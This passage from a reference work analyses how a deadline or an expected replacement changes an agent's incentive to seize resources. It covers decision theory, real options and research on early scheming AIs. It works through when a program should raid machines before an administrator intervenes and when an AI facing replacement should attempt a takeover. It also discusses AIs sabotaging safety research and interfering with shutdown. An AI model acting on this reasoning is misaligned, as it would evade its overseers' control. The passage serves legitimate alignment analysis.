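steps left. In the capital model, L is 1 and c/y is 4, so new capital pays with more than five steps left, counting the current one. The prime-finder might have three ways to improve its output, the last of them added here for illustration.

| Resource | Lead time | Cost divided by added yield | Pays with more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over two machines | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 1.5 hours left |
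| Borrowing two machines on request | 24 hours | 0 | 24 hours left |
| Writing a search program twice as fast | 40 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours left |

A program with 48 hours left has plenty of time to benefit from the machines but too little to benefit from writing the new software. If it could write the software in 4 hours, it would need only 8 hours left for the work to be worthwhile.

The time left can also determine which of two resources in the same place supplies more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day and holds, on average, on the order of 10⁸ joules in living matter. Sunlight would therefore take about ten days to deliver as much energy as burning the living matter, even if building solar panels took no time or energy. An agent with a year left gets most of its energy from sunlight, while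 one with two days left gets most of it from the living matter, which it can burn at once.

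## When does a near deadline make seizing resources more attractive?

The comparison between sunlight and living matter assumed that nobody would respond to what the agent took. Often someone can punish the agent for taking a resource, or lend it the same resource if it waits. A near stop can then make seizure more attractive for reasons other than payback time. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

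### Penalties that the stop cuts short

Suppose that seizing a resource gains an agent g at once and costs it p in each of the n steps it has left, for example because someone restricts what it can do from then on. With running reward and no discounting, the seizure pays when

$$g>p\,n.$$

The prime-finding program might find 10 extra primes by raiding a neighbour's machines. The administrator would then slow the program's own machine, so that it finds half a prime fewer in each remaining hour. With 100 hours left, the penalty is 50 primes and the raid isn't worthwhile. With 20 hours left, the penalty equals the gain. With five hours left, the penalty is only 2.5 primes, so the raid is worthwhile under the same rule.

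For a discounting agent that never stops, the same penalty always adds up to p/(1−γ), so an opportunity that doesn't tempt the agent today won't tempt it later.

The condition g > pn applies to an opportunity that won't come back. If the program can raid its neighbour at any time, it does best to wait until its last hour, when the penalty is half a prime. As long as g is greater than p, this is true whether 20 hours or 20,000 remain, so having more time left delays the seizure but doesn't prevent it.

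The best moment to seize resources comes earlier if the agent needs time to use them. Suppose a program finds one prime an hour by searching honestly. It could instead spend an hour taking over two more machines and then find three primes an hour for ten hours, until the administrator notices and switches everything off. The takeover yields at most 30 primes. If the program has to decide now or never, the takeover yields more primes than honest searching when between 2 and 29 hours are left. If it can choose its moment, it finds the most primes by searching honestly until 11 hours are left and then taking the machines, so that the administrator notices just as the program is about to be deleted anyway.

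Faster detection reduces the gain from this kind of timing. A single immediate penalty also works, because it doesn't need time to accumulate. If the administrator removes more than 10 primes from the program's tally right after the raid, the raid is a net loss even in the last hour. A penalty can also fall on something the agent values after the stop. If the agent would lose L of that value, the condition becomes g > pn + L. L is zero for the prime-finder because it values nothing after its deletion.

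A fine can't take more than the agent has, so an agent with little risks less by attempting a seizure that might fail. Suppose a raid has an even chance of gaining 10 primes and an even chance of leading to a fine of 100. A program with 200 primes on its tally loses 45 on average by trying. A program with 4 primes can lose only those 4, so it gains 3 on average.

### An agent with little left to lose

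Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents in this position. Every outcome has a reward R, positive or negative, which changes the agent's budget b. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and collects nothing more. The reward that it experiences is therefore

$$\max(-b,\;R),$$

and its task is to maximise the sum of these rewards over a fixed number of steps. Nothing in that task expresses a taste for risk or for safety.

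An action's value has two parts. The first is the immediate reward with losses cut off at b, which favours risky actions. The second is the value of later steps, which the agent receives only if it survives, so it favours safe actions. This second part shrinks as the stop approaches.

In one example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's satisfaction, and the user leaves when that satisfaction runs out. Asking for more detail always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise.

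| Reply | Average reward in full | Average for an assistant with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant does best with the very detailed answer because it bears only 10 of the 100 points of damage. With one round left, it makes the same choice at any budget below 50.

With a long run ahead, a low budget has the opposite effect. The assistant asks for detail, because losing the user would mean losing all its later rewards. In this example, it switches away from the risky answer when somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds lie ahead. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If an action gives the agent a sufficiently better chance of surviving, an agent with a small budget and a long horizon chooses it even when its average reward is lower. Close to the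 horizon, an agent with a small enough budget chooses the action with the greatest upside, meaning the chance of a good outcome times its average reward. With a large enough budget, an agent chooses the action with the highest average reward, and the budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches.

The theorem on risk-seeking gives a strict sufficient condition. At the last step, the risky action's upside must exceed the alternative's by at least the budget. In the example the difference is 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees the risky answer only for budgets up to 0.5, although the assistant chooses it for budgets up to almost 50.

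In a coin game that Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave to several language models, the best first choice depends on how many rounds are left. The player starts with 1 dollar. A silver coin always pays 1 dollar, and a golden coin wins or loses 10 dollars with equal probability, which averages zero. With three rounds left, starting with gold leads to an average final budget of 6.88 dollars, compared with 6.50 for silver, because a player with 1 dollar can lose only that dollar. Gold is at least as good a first choice as silver with up to eight rounds left, but silver is strictly better from nine rounds on. With ten rounds left, the average final budget is 11 dollars after starting with silver and 10 after starting with gold.

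Larger penalties don't help against this kind of risk-taking. If a very dissatisfied user counted for −1,000 instead of −100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a designer who can change only the rewards for outcomes has to make a safe alternative more attractive. They prove that this works if the safe action and the risky one have no outcomes in common. In the example, the designer could add more than 8 to the reward for the neutral outcome, which results only from asking for detail. Increasing the reward for satisfied users wouldn't help, because the moderate answer and the very detailed one both produce them.

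The model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly. It also describes gambling rather than seizing resources, though the two are similar when someone else bears the losses.

### A target to reach in time

An agent may also take risks near the stop because it has to reach a target. Suppose it has 25 units, needs 100, and can make even-money bets that it wins with probability 0.6. If it has unlimited time and stakes one unit at a time, its chance of reaching 100 before it runs out of money is

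$$\frac{1-(2/3)^{25}}{1-(2/3)^{100}}\approx 0.99996.$$

Suppose an agent has 25 units, needs 100, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.6. If it stakes one unit at a time, its advantage accumulates, but it gains an average of only 0.2 units per bet, so it needs about 375 bets to win the missing 75 units. With only two bets left, it has to stake all 25 units and then all 50 to reach 100, which succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

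For the cases in between, we can list all the possible sequences of wins and losses. Because the agent starts with a quarter of its target, it can choose its stakes so that it finishes with 100 after a quarter of the sequences and with nothing after the rest. It does best by choosing the sequences with the most wins. With two bets, there are four sequences, and the agent can reach 100 only after the one with two wins. With five bets, there are 32, and it can reach 100 after eight: the one with five wins, all five with four wins, and two of those with three.

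| Bets left | Best chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

With 100 bets left, the agent starts by staking about 3 units. With a quarter as many bets left and the same distance to its target, it should stake about twice as much.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage explained a different reason for large stakes in their book *How to Gamble If You Must*. They considered a gambler who has to reach a target at unfavourable odds, with no deadline. One of the best strategies is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If the chance of winning each bet in the example were 0.4, bold play would reach 100 with probability 0.16, while one-unit bets would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts. Each bet at bad odds loses money on average, so the gambler should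 make few of them. An agent with good odds doesn't have this reason to bet large, and does so only because it is short of time.

Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the best strategy for an investor who can divide wealth between risky stocks and a safe asset at every moment and wants the best chance of reaching a given sum by a fixed date. With a single stock whose average growth and volatility are constant, the strategy is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the stock finishes above a certain price and nothing otherwise. Choosing the sequences with the most wins is the betting equivalent. Those sequences are the same whether the chance of winning each bet is 0.51 or 0.9, so the stakes that cover them are also the same, even though the chance of success is very different. For the same reason, Browne's strategy doesn't depend on the stock's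 average growth. Krabichler and Wunsch (2021), in *Hedging Goals*, extend the connection with options to investors with different degrees of risk aversion.

The table also shows when a seizure is worthwhile. Suppose the agent can try to take the missing 75 units instead of betting, and failure leaves it with nothing. With 100 bets left, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 91 percent. With two bets left, that threshold falls to 36 percent. With one left, the agent can't reach its target by betting, so any chance of a successful seizure is an improvement. A penalty deters this agent only if it affects whether the agent reaches the target.

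An agent that maximises its expected total reward has no such motive. Suppose the prime-finder has two hours left, in which it can either search and find 2 primes or try a raid that yields 4 primes with probability 0.36 and nothing otherwise. The raid yields 1.44 primes on average, so it should search. If it had to find at least 4 primes, it would raid, because 2 would be worth no more to it than zero. In the betting example, each unit staked gains 0.2 on average, so an agent that has no target and wants as many units as possible stakes everything on every bet, whether 2 bets remain or 200.

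A target also limits how much the agent wants. Once it has 100 units, it has no reason to bet or seize more, however much time is left, whereas the agent without a target continues.

### Waiting for permission

Early in this reference, an administrator was willing to lend the prime-finder two extra machines after a day's wait. Suppose that seizing them without permission takes an hour and brings a penalty of one prime in every later hour. If the program has n hours left and seizes them, it then nets two primes an hour from its three machines, or 2(n−1) in total. If it requests them and searches with its own machine during the 24-hour wait, it gets 24 + 3(n−24) primes, provided n is more than 24.

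With more than 46 hours left, the request is better. With 3 to 45 hours left, the takeover is best, and with one hour left, the program should just search. In the middle range, the machines are still worth having, but there is too little time to get them by asking.

A rival can also make seizing resources more attractive, even when the stop is still far away. With 100 hours left, requesting the spare machines gives 252 primes and taking them gives 198. But if another program will take the machines before the administrator approves the request, a prime-finder that waits will have only its own machine and find 100 primes, so the takeover is better. The rival's arrival is a deadline only for getting the machines, so a program that gets them first can still use them for 99 hours.

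### AI systems that expect a successor

*Can the AI afford to wait* applies this reasoning to an AI whose developers may change its goal or abandon it for a better, newer model. If waiting is very risky, the AI must weigh the danger of attempting a takeover before it has the resources to succeed against that of losing any chance to try.

Let p be the chance that an AI's attempt to seize resources succeeds now, and P the chance that it would succeed later, when the AI is stronger. Let s be the chance that the AI will still be running with the same goal at that later time. If the AI gets nothing unless it succeeds, it should act now when p > sP. For example, with a 2 percent chance of success now and a 50 percent chance later, it should act now if s is below 4 percent. An AI that is certain its developers will replace it before then has s = 0, so it should act now even if its chance of success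 is very small.

The argument applies only to an AI whose goals extend past the stop. If an AI's reward ends when its developers replace it, the AI doesn't care what its successor does, and a takeover is worth only the reward it can collect before then. For example, an AI that cares only about the primes it finds before it is replaced has no reason to object to a successor that looks for perfect squares, but an AI that wants as many primes as possible to be found, by anyone at any time, does.

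The AI's decision also depends on what it would get if it didn't try. Let v be the value of leaving things alone, as a fraction of the value of a successful takeover. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, an AI with no later chance should try only when p > v. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, is largely about what v might be and how people could raise it. In the paper, a schemer is an AI that strategically hides goals its developers didn't intend. An early schemer has at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, by itself or through a successor it has shaped, and should expect more capable systems to make it obsolete.

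To keep some influence, such an AI needs a successor that gains power and is willing to serve its goals. The successor might happen to have similar goals, but it probably won't if training gives misaligned systems one of many possible goals more or less at random. The successor might reward the AI for its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance. The AI could also try to influence the successor's training. It would then have to instill chosen goals in another system, which its own developers had failed to do, and it would have to do so covertly, possibly before it had worked out what it wanted.

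Despite these weak prospects, the early AI in the story that opens the essay never makes a desperate attempt. It finds security holes in its datacentre, judges that none is promising enough to risk discovery, and quietly sabotages safety research. A later system takes over. Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* similarly assumes that a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it thought it had at least some realistic chance of success. The same framework covers smaller acts, such as interfering with shutdown or supporting another AI's bid for power. An AI with little time left may find these more attractive than a takeover because they can be much more likely to succeed.

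Redwood Research proposes that people offer such an AI a deal in which they donate to a foundation that acts on its behalf if it reveals its misalignment and stops sabotaging research. If the AI has a 1 percent chance of taking over, a deal worth 2 percent as much to it as a successful takeover is better than an attempt, even if it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that people will keep their word. If the AI's satisfaction grows in proportion to the resources it controls, the donation would have to be 2 percent of the future's resources, which is an enormous amount. If its wants are modest or easily satisfied, a very small donation could be enough.

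Payments after the stop have the same weakness as penalties after it. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow until people can check whether the AI kept its promises, and notes that this suits AIs that don't discount the future heavily. An AI whose reward ends when it is replaced would give such a payment no weight. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term, mainly because people may struggle to make long-term promises credible. Such deals would also work better for an AI with little time left.

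The argument for acting early holds for an AI that has lasting goals, can expect nothing good from its successors or from people, and has little to lose by failing. These conditions are hard to meet, and people can remove one of them by making a believable offer. But the argument can hold even if the AI doesn't expect to succeed, so poor odds of success alone are not much reassurance.

### Evidence from insecure ownership

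Owners who may lose their property face a similar choice between using a resource now and investing in it for later. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) compares how countries with more and less secure ownership use their forests and oil. In its model, an owner loses an investment with probability π each year and discounts income at an interest rate r, so next year's income has a weight of (1−π)/(1+r). The loss comes at a random time, like the random stop in an earlier section, rather than at a fixed one. With r at 5 percent, a 10 percent annual risk of loss shortens the owner's effective horizon from 21 years to 7.

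A shorter horizon encourages an owner to harvest existing resources sooner but discourages investment in resources that pay off slowly. Suppose a forest grows by 8 percent a year and the owner can cut it at almost no cost. With interest at 5 percent, the owner should let it grow only if the annual risk of losing it is below about 2.8 percent. An oil well that costs ten times its annual yield and then produces indefinitely is worth drilling only if the risk is below about 4.5 percent. So if the risk rises from 1 to 10 percent, shortening the expected horizon, the owner should cut down the forest at once but leave the oil in the ground.

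Bohn and Deacon find in their data that greater ownership risk goes with less forest cover, slower oil exploration and, contrary to the usual view, slower oil extraction. They attribute the slower extraction to the amount of equipment that extracting oil requires.

To measure ownership risk, Bohn and Deacon first estimated how political conditions affect investment across 3,225 country-years, controlling for income, schooling and trade. Parliamentary democracies invested more than monarchies by 8.5 percent of national output, a large difference given an average investment rate of 16.3 percent. A one-point increase in the annual probability of a revolution was associated with a 0.14-point fall in the investment rate. They then combined the political effects into an index of ownership security and used it to explain the number of wells drilled per year, controlling for geology, oil price, depth,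 crude quality and land area. In 643 observations, a change of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a 46 percent change in drilling.

The effect remains substantial in other versions of the analysis. Bohn and Deacon estimate the elasticity of drilling with respect to ownership security at 1.45 in their main analysis, 0.99 when they allow for differences between continents, and 1.15 when they correct for correlation between years and add a time trend. But these estimates come from comparing countries, not from experiments, so the index may pick up other differences. For instance, political purges appear to raise investment, and Bohn and Deacon suspect this reflects a difference between African and Latin American countries that their model omits.

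The prediction changes if a firm already has equipment. When the risk of expropriation rises, a firm with working pumps has reason to extract oil faster, before it loses the field. Over time, the same risk discourages it from replacing the pumps, so extraction slows. Ownership risk changes too slowly in the data for Bohn and Deacon to separate the two effects, so their estimate for oil production combines them. In the journal version, Deacon and Bohn (2000) also conclude that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances. In *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012) describe the evidence as mixed and try to account for it with a model in which several firms share a resource and don't know in advance which of them will lose access.

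## What does the theory of real options add?

In most of the examples so far, the agent knew what a resource would yield before it tried to get it. An agent that doesn't know may do better to put off the decision until it has learned more, especially if it can't undo a bad purchase. Economists call the right to make such a commitment later a real option, by analogy with the options that traders buy and sell on financial markets. (Examples below without a named source were worked out for this report.)

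### When waiting has a value

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can't restore the ecology once it has built the canal, but if it defers building, it can always build later. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin.

Waiting has this kind of value when the action is hard to reverse, its payoff is uncertain, and news about the payoff will arrive while the decision is still open. Arrow and Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry the same year, for land that a planner could either preserve or permanently develop. A planner who expects to learn more has a stronger case for postponing development than one who ignores that possibility. The OECD defines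 "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists the opportunity to learn as a separate requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

McDonald and Siegel calculate the margin for a project that costs a fixed amount and whose value drifts up and down at random. If the investor can wait forever, it should invest once the project's value reaches ε/(ε−1) times its cost, where ε is the positive solution of

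$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\varepsilon(\varepsilon-1)+\alpha\,\varepsilon=r.$$

Here σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value, α its expected growth rate, and r the interest rate. With no expected growth, an interest rate of 2 percent and a volatility of about 14 percent, ε is 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If volatility is instead 20 percent, the figure McDonald and Siegel give for the stock market, the threshold rises to 2.6 times the cost. Their published article (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) also reports that, for investors who dislike risk but hold many different assets, waiting until the benefits are twice the cost can be optimal at reasonable parameter values.

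The best-known account of the theory is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Finite project life and uncertainty effects on investment* (Gryglewicz, Huisman and Kort, 2008) notes that the real options literature usually assumes that a project, once started, earns revenue forever. That assumption poorly fits an agent that will stop at a fixed time.

### Buy now or wait a step

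Suppose an agent can trade 10 units of reward for a resource that yields 2 in the current step. From the next step on, the resource yields either 3 or 1 per step until the stop, with equal probability. The agent can make the trade now or wait one step, see which yield the resource will have, and then decide. The agent collects running reward, doesn't discount, and can't trade the resource back for reward.

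With six steps left, an agent that buys the resource now gets 2 units in the first step and an average of 2 in each of the other five. That is 12 units for 10, a net gain of 2. If the agent waits and the news is good, it gets 15 units for 10, a gain of 5. If the news is bad, it doesn't buy and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is therefore 2.5.

| Steps left | Buy now | Wait | Best choice | Value of the news to an agent that waits | Gain from being able to wait |
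|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 0 | Never buy | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Wait | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | Wait | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | Either | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.5 | Buy now | 1.5 | 0 |

The last column compares waiting with the better of buying now and never buying. The gain is largest with five steps left and zero at both ends of the table, so the value of waiting doesn't have to decline steadily as the stop gets closer. With four steps left, even the better resource would yield only 9 after a step's wait, which is less than it costs. With eight steps left, the news is useful but worth less than the 2 units the agent gives up by waiting. From eleven steps on, even the worse resource repays its cost, so the news can't improve the decision.

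The news and the right to wait can have different values. With eight steps left, the news is worth 1.5 to an agent that has to wait anyway, but nothing to one that can buy now. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, though one sets a bound on the other. He adds that some of these conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose how much to develop, not just all or nothing. Agents that gather resources bit by bit have this kind of choice.

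Any one of three changes would remove the agent's reason to wait. If the yield were certain to stay at 2, or if the agent learned nothing before its next decision, it would only lose a step's yield by waiting. If it could return the resource at the second step for a full refund, then with five steps left it would gain 3 on average by buying now, compared with 1 by waiting. Buying now would still be better with a partial refund of more than 6.

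The gain from being able to wait peaks at intermediate run lengths only if the bad outcome is mild. Suppose the resource yields either 4 or 0 from the next step on, which leaves the average unchanged. If it yields 0, the agent never recovers what it spent, however long the run. The gain from being able to wait is then 3 with either five or five hundred steps left, 1 with four, and zero with three.

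The value of waiting also depends on how information arrives. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever the planner decides. But if the agent can learn the yield only by owning some of the resource, waiting teaches it nothing. Suppose it can buy a tenth of the resource for 1 unit and the rest later. With six steps left, buying the tenth first and then deciding about the rest gains 2.45 on average, compared with 2 for buying everything at once. So uncertainty can also be a reason to acquire a little early, just as a diner with many visits left has reason to try a new restaurant.

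### Two kinds of deadline

A deadline can end either the benefits of a resource or the agent's chance to get it. These two kinds of deadline have opposite effects on an agent that is waiting for news.

Because a fixed stop ends a resource's benefits, a resource with a constant yield loses 1/n of its remaining value with each step, where n is the number of steps left. That is 5 percent with 20 steps left and 25 percent with four. McDonald and Siegel's formula allows for such a decline, though only at a constant rate. At an interest rate of 2 percent and a volatility of about 14 percent, the value at which buying becomes better than waiting falls from 2.00 times the cost with no decline to 1.20 times with a yearly decline of 5 percent and 1.04 times with a decline of 25 percent. But an agent near a fixed stop doesn't necessarily buy more readily, because the resource eventually becomes worth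 less than it costs. In the buy-or-wait example, this happens with four steps left.

The agent's chance to act can also expire while the benefits continue. With six steps left in the buy-or-wait example, the agent does best to wait for the news. If the seller withdraws the offer at the end of the current step, the agent has to decide before the news arrives. Buying now gains 2 on average, which is better than nothing, so the agent buys, and half the time it gets the bad resource and loses 3. The expiring offer makes the agent commit on weaker evidence, even though the resource is no better than before.

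Gryglewicz and colleagues calculate both effects for a firm that can pay 10 for a project with uncertain revenue. Their formula gives the yearly revenue at which the firm should invest. The table uses their main parameter values, with revenue growth of 8 percent a year and volatility of 20 percent.

| How long the project earns revenue | Revenue needed if the firm can wait forever | Revenue needed if it must decide now |
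|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.68 | 1.43 |
| 30 years | 1.59 | 0.85 |
| Forever | 1.43 | 0.76 |

A shorter project needs more revenue to be worthwhile, but the required revenue falls by almost half as the deadline for investing approaches. When Gryglewicz and colleagues give the firm ten years to decide, it starts out requiring nearly the same revenue as a firm that can wait forever. At low volatility, the revenue required for a ten-year project hardly changes for most of the decision period, then drops suddenly near the end. Someone who watched the firm pass up opportunities for nine years could easily misjudge what it would accept in the last few months.

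Their model also shows that waiting can be the best choice even without uncertainty. With no volatility, the firm should wait to start a ten-year project until revenue reaches 5.52, although the project would break even at 1.10. Revenue is growing, so starting later gives the firm ten better years. An agent with a fixed stop has less reason to wait, because waiting uses up years in which it could benefit.

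The paper's main result is that more uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner if the project is short, because investors demand a higher return on riskier projects, which makes holding the option more expensive. In the paper's model, more uncertainty always raises the threshold for investing if it doesn't affect the discount rate, as for an agent that cares only about its average total reward.

An opportunity may also disappear at an unknown time, for instance because a rival brings out a better product. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In their main example, adding a yearly risk of 3 percent to an interest rate of 2 percent lowers the threshold from 2.00 times the cost to 1.56 times. *Effects of creative destruction on the size and timing of an investment* (Balter, Huisman and Kort, 2022) finds that, in a market with two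 firms, a finite project life weakens the incentive to invest before the other firm does. A rival therefore gives an agent less reason to hurry if what they are competing for won't last.

An AI that expects its developers to replace it faces something close to the second kind of deadline if its goals extend past the replacement, and something close to the first kind if its reward ends there. For the AI with lasting goals, doing nothing is the irreversible step, so the usual advice to keep options open no longer clearly favours waiting.

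Both kinds of deadline can apply to the same project. *Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) studies a firm that earns 3,000 if it finishes a research project within 20 units of time and nothing if it doesn't. The firm can spend up to 500 per unit of time on making progress, and it pays another 5 per unit of time to keep the project alive, whether or not it is making progress. The expected cost of finishing goes up and down at random.

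With all 20 units of time left, the firm should work on the project only if the expected remaining cost is below 1,934. Between 1,934 and 4,481, it should pay the 5 and wait in case the estimate falls, and at 4,481 it should give up. As the deadline approaches, the highest cost at which it should work rises to 2,361, probably with about five units left, and then falls because too little time remains to finish. Near the end, the firm should even work on projects that it can finish only with luck. According to Rötzer, the limit rises because the value of waiting falls faster than the value of continuing the work. These figures come from one numerical example, and the size of the peak depends on how uncertain the cost is and how fast the firm can work.

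### How the threshold falls near expiry

Suppose an agent can make one permanent acquisition. It sees one candidate per step, must accept or reject it at once, and gets a benefit between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The benefit doesn't depend on when the agent accepts. At the last candidate, it should take anything. With one more candidate to come, it should accept only a benefit above 0.5, the average of what it would get by rejecting the current one. If $v$ is the threshold with k candidates still to come, the threshold with k+1 to come is

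$$\frac{1+v^2}{2}.$$

| Candidates still to come | Lowest benefit worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 |

The agent lowers its standards slowly at first and then quickly, although each candidate is as good on average as the one before.

An American call option works in a similar way. It gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) at any time up to an expiry date. A holder who buys early starts to collect the share's dividends but gives up the interest the strike price would have earned and the chance not to buy if the share price falls. Buying early is therefore worthwhile only if the share price is above some threshold. As expiry approaches, a large fall in the remaining time becomes less likely, so protection against it is worth less and the threshold drops.

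For an option with a strike price of 100, an interest rate of 6 percent, dividends of 3 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, McDonald and Siegel's formula gives an exercise threshold of 300 if the option never expires. Just before expiry, protection against a fall in the share price is worth almost nothing to a holder who is nearly certain to buy, so only dividends and interest matter. They balance at a share price of 200, where 3 percent of the share price equals 6 percent of the strike price. *A unified approach to determining the early exercise boundary position at expiry* (2010) derives this limit for a general class of contracts.

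*Early exercise boundary for American type of floating strike Asian option* (2009) quotes an approximation for how the threshold approaches its limit. With a time τ left, in years, the threshold is about

$$S_{\text{limit}}\,\big(1+0.639\,\sigma\sqrt{\tau}\big),$$

where $S_{\text{limit}}$ is 200 in the example. That is about 213 with three months left and 204 with one week left. At the moment of expiry, the threshold drops from 200 to 100, since the holder can't earn any more interest by waiting and should buy at any price above the strike.

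Interest alone causes that last drop. For an agent that doesn't discount, the interest rate is zero and the limit is the strike price, so its threshold falls to the project's cost without a jump. McDonald and Siegel likewise note that an investor who reaches the expiry date should invest whenever the project is worth more than it costs.

If the share pays no dividends, the holder should never buy before expiry, because they lose nothing by waiting. A power-seeking agent rewarded only for its final state is in an equivalent position. As in the hub example, it has no reason to commit itself before the last step at which it still has time. The fact that it makes no irreversible moves early in the run is therefore no evidence about what it will do at the end.

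### The square-root rule

For an option whose strike price equals the current share price, a simple rule shows how its value depends on the time left:

$$\text{value}\approx 0.4\times\text{price}\times\text{volatility}\times\sqrt{\text{time left}}.$$

*On expansions for the Black-Scholes prices and hedge parameters* (2018) derives the rule, the Brenner–Subrahmanyam approximation, from the standard Black–Scholes pricing model. With a share price of 100, a volatility of 20 percent and no interest, the rule gives an option value of about 8.0 with a year left and 4.0 with three months left. The exact formula in *How close are the option pricing formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?* (2007) gives 7.97 and 3.99.

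The square root appears because independent price changes partly cancel out, so the typical price move grows with the square root of time. The option pays the amount of any rise and nothing after a fall, so on average it pays half the average size of a move. For a bell curve, the average move is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the average payoff is about 0.4 of it. An option with a year left loses about 1.1 of its 8.0 in the first three months but 4.0 in the last three.

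Applying this rule to an agent with a fixed stop is usually a mistake. The option's holder keeps the share after expiry, but the agent's benefits end at the stop. Suppose an agent can take on a resource for good, and its yield per step, after running costs, is currently zero. The yield changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 at each step. If the agent picks a moment m in advance at which to decide, its average gain is about

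$$0.4\sqrt m\,(n-m),$$

because the news it has by then is worth 0.4√m for each of the n−m steps that remain. The best moment is a third of the way through the run. The gain is then about 51 with 48 steps left, but only 6.4 with 12. So a quarter of the time leaves the agent with an eighth of the value, not half of it.

The rule also fails if the strike price is far from the current price. *How close are the option pricing formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?* gives a formula for other strike prices, based on Louis Bachelier's assumption that price changes follow a bell curve. With a price of 100, a strike of 120 and a yearly standard deviation of 20, the option is worth 1.67 with a year left and 0.08 with three months left, a twentieth as much. At a strike of 80, its value falls only from 21.67 to 20.08, or about 7%. A long shot therefore becomes almost worthless well before the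 deadline, while an opportunity that is already good keeps most of its value.

Very uncertain prospects are another exception, because the rule's error grows with the cube of the product of volatility and the square root of time. At a volatility of 100 percent and with 16 years left, the rule values the option at 160, which is more than the share is worth, while the exact figure is 95. The rule also assumes that news arrives in many small pieces. If an agent expects all the news on one day, an option that lasts until that day keeps its value until then, but one that expires the day before is worthless.

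### Who is uncertain

POWER and real-option value both measure the worth of having choices, but they differ in who is uncertain. POWER averages over reward functions because an observer doesn't know which one the agent has, though the agent does. In real-options theory, the goal is fixed and the agent doesn't know what its actions will bring.

If the agent in the buy-or-wait example already knows the yield, it gains nothing by waiting. With five steps left, it buys at once if the yield will be 3 and never buys if it will be 1. Waiting to learn therefore has no real-option value for an agent that is certain of its goal and its world, although such an agent may still delay if a payoff is growing. Even under such certainty, most possible goals may favour keeping options open, as in the hub example, where the agent knew every reward before it moved.

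Agents respond to a deadline differently depending on when they learn their rewards. If they learned them only on reaching the hub, the hub's average advantage over the dead end with n steps left would still be (n−1)/6. But all of them would choose the hub with two or more steps left, compared with about 60 to 65 percent of agents that already know their rewards. With a penalty of 0.5 for entering the hub, all of them would enter with five or more steps left and none with three or fewer, whereas the share of agents entering would decline gradually as the deadline approached if they already knew their rewards.

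The two theories can also differ on taking resources. A high-POWER position is attractive to most agents that know what they want. But if getting there requires a step the agent can't undo, such as openly breaking with its operators, an agent that expects useful news has a reason to wait, and POWER doesn't include that reason. The reason disappears if the news arrives, if no more is coming, or if the chance to act is about to expire.

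The effect of giving an agent better information therefore depends on why it has kept its options open. An agent that was waiting to learn whether seizing power would succeed may go ahead once it learns that the odds are good. If it already knew the odds and kept its options open because that served its goal better, the same information would change nothing.

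## Would a short fixed lifetime keep an AI system from seeking power?

An AI has little reason to seek power that it can't gain and use before it stops caring about the results. Carlsmith makes this one of his conditions for power-seeking that could make people lose control of AI. The AI must care, at least in part, about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain the power and benefit from it. In his example, an AI has to finish a coding task within ten minutes. Extra computers would help, but the AI may not have time to break into them.

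The time horizon an AI needs for power-seeking to be worthwhile depends on how quickly it can gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects many of the worst forms of power-seeking, which involve large amounts of resources, to require a fair amount of patience.

A short horizon makes power less attractive, but it can also make failure less of a deterrent. Carlsmith describes an employee who has an even chance of successfully stealing 10 million dollars, after which she would have to live abroad under a new identity. If she cared only about the coming week, most of the money would be worth nothing to her, but most of the punishment wouldn't worry her either.

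### Proposals to limit an AI's concern to a short period

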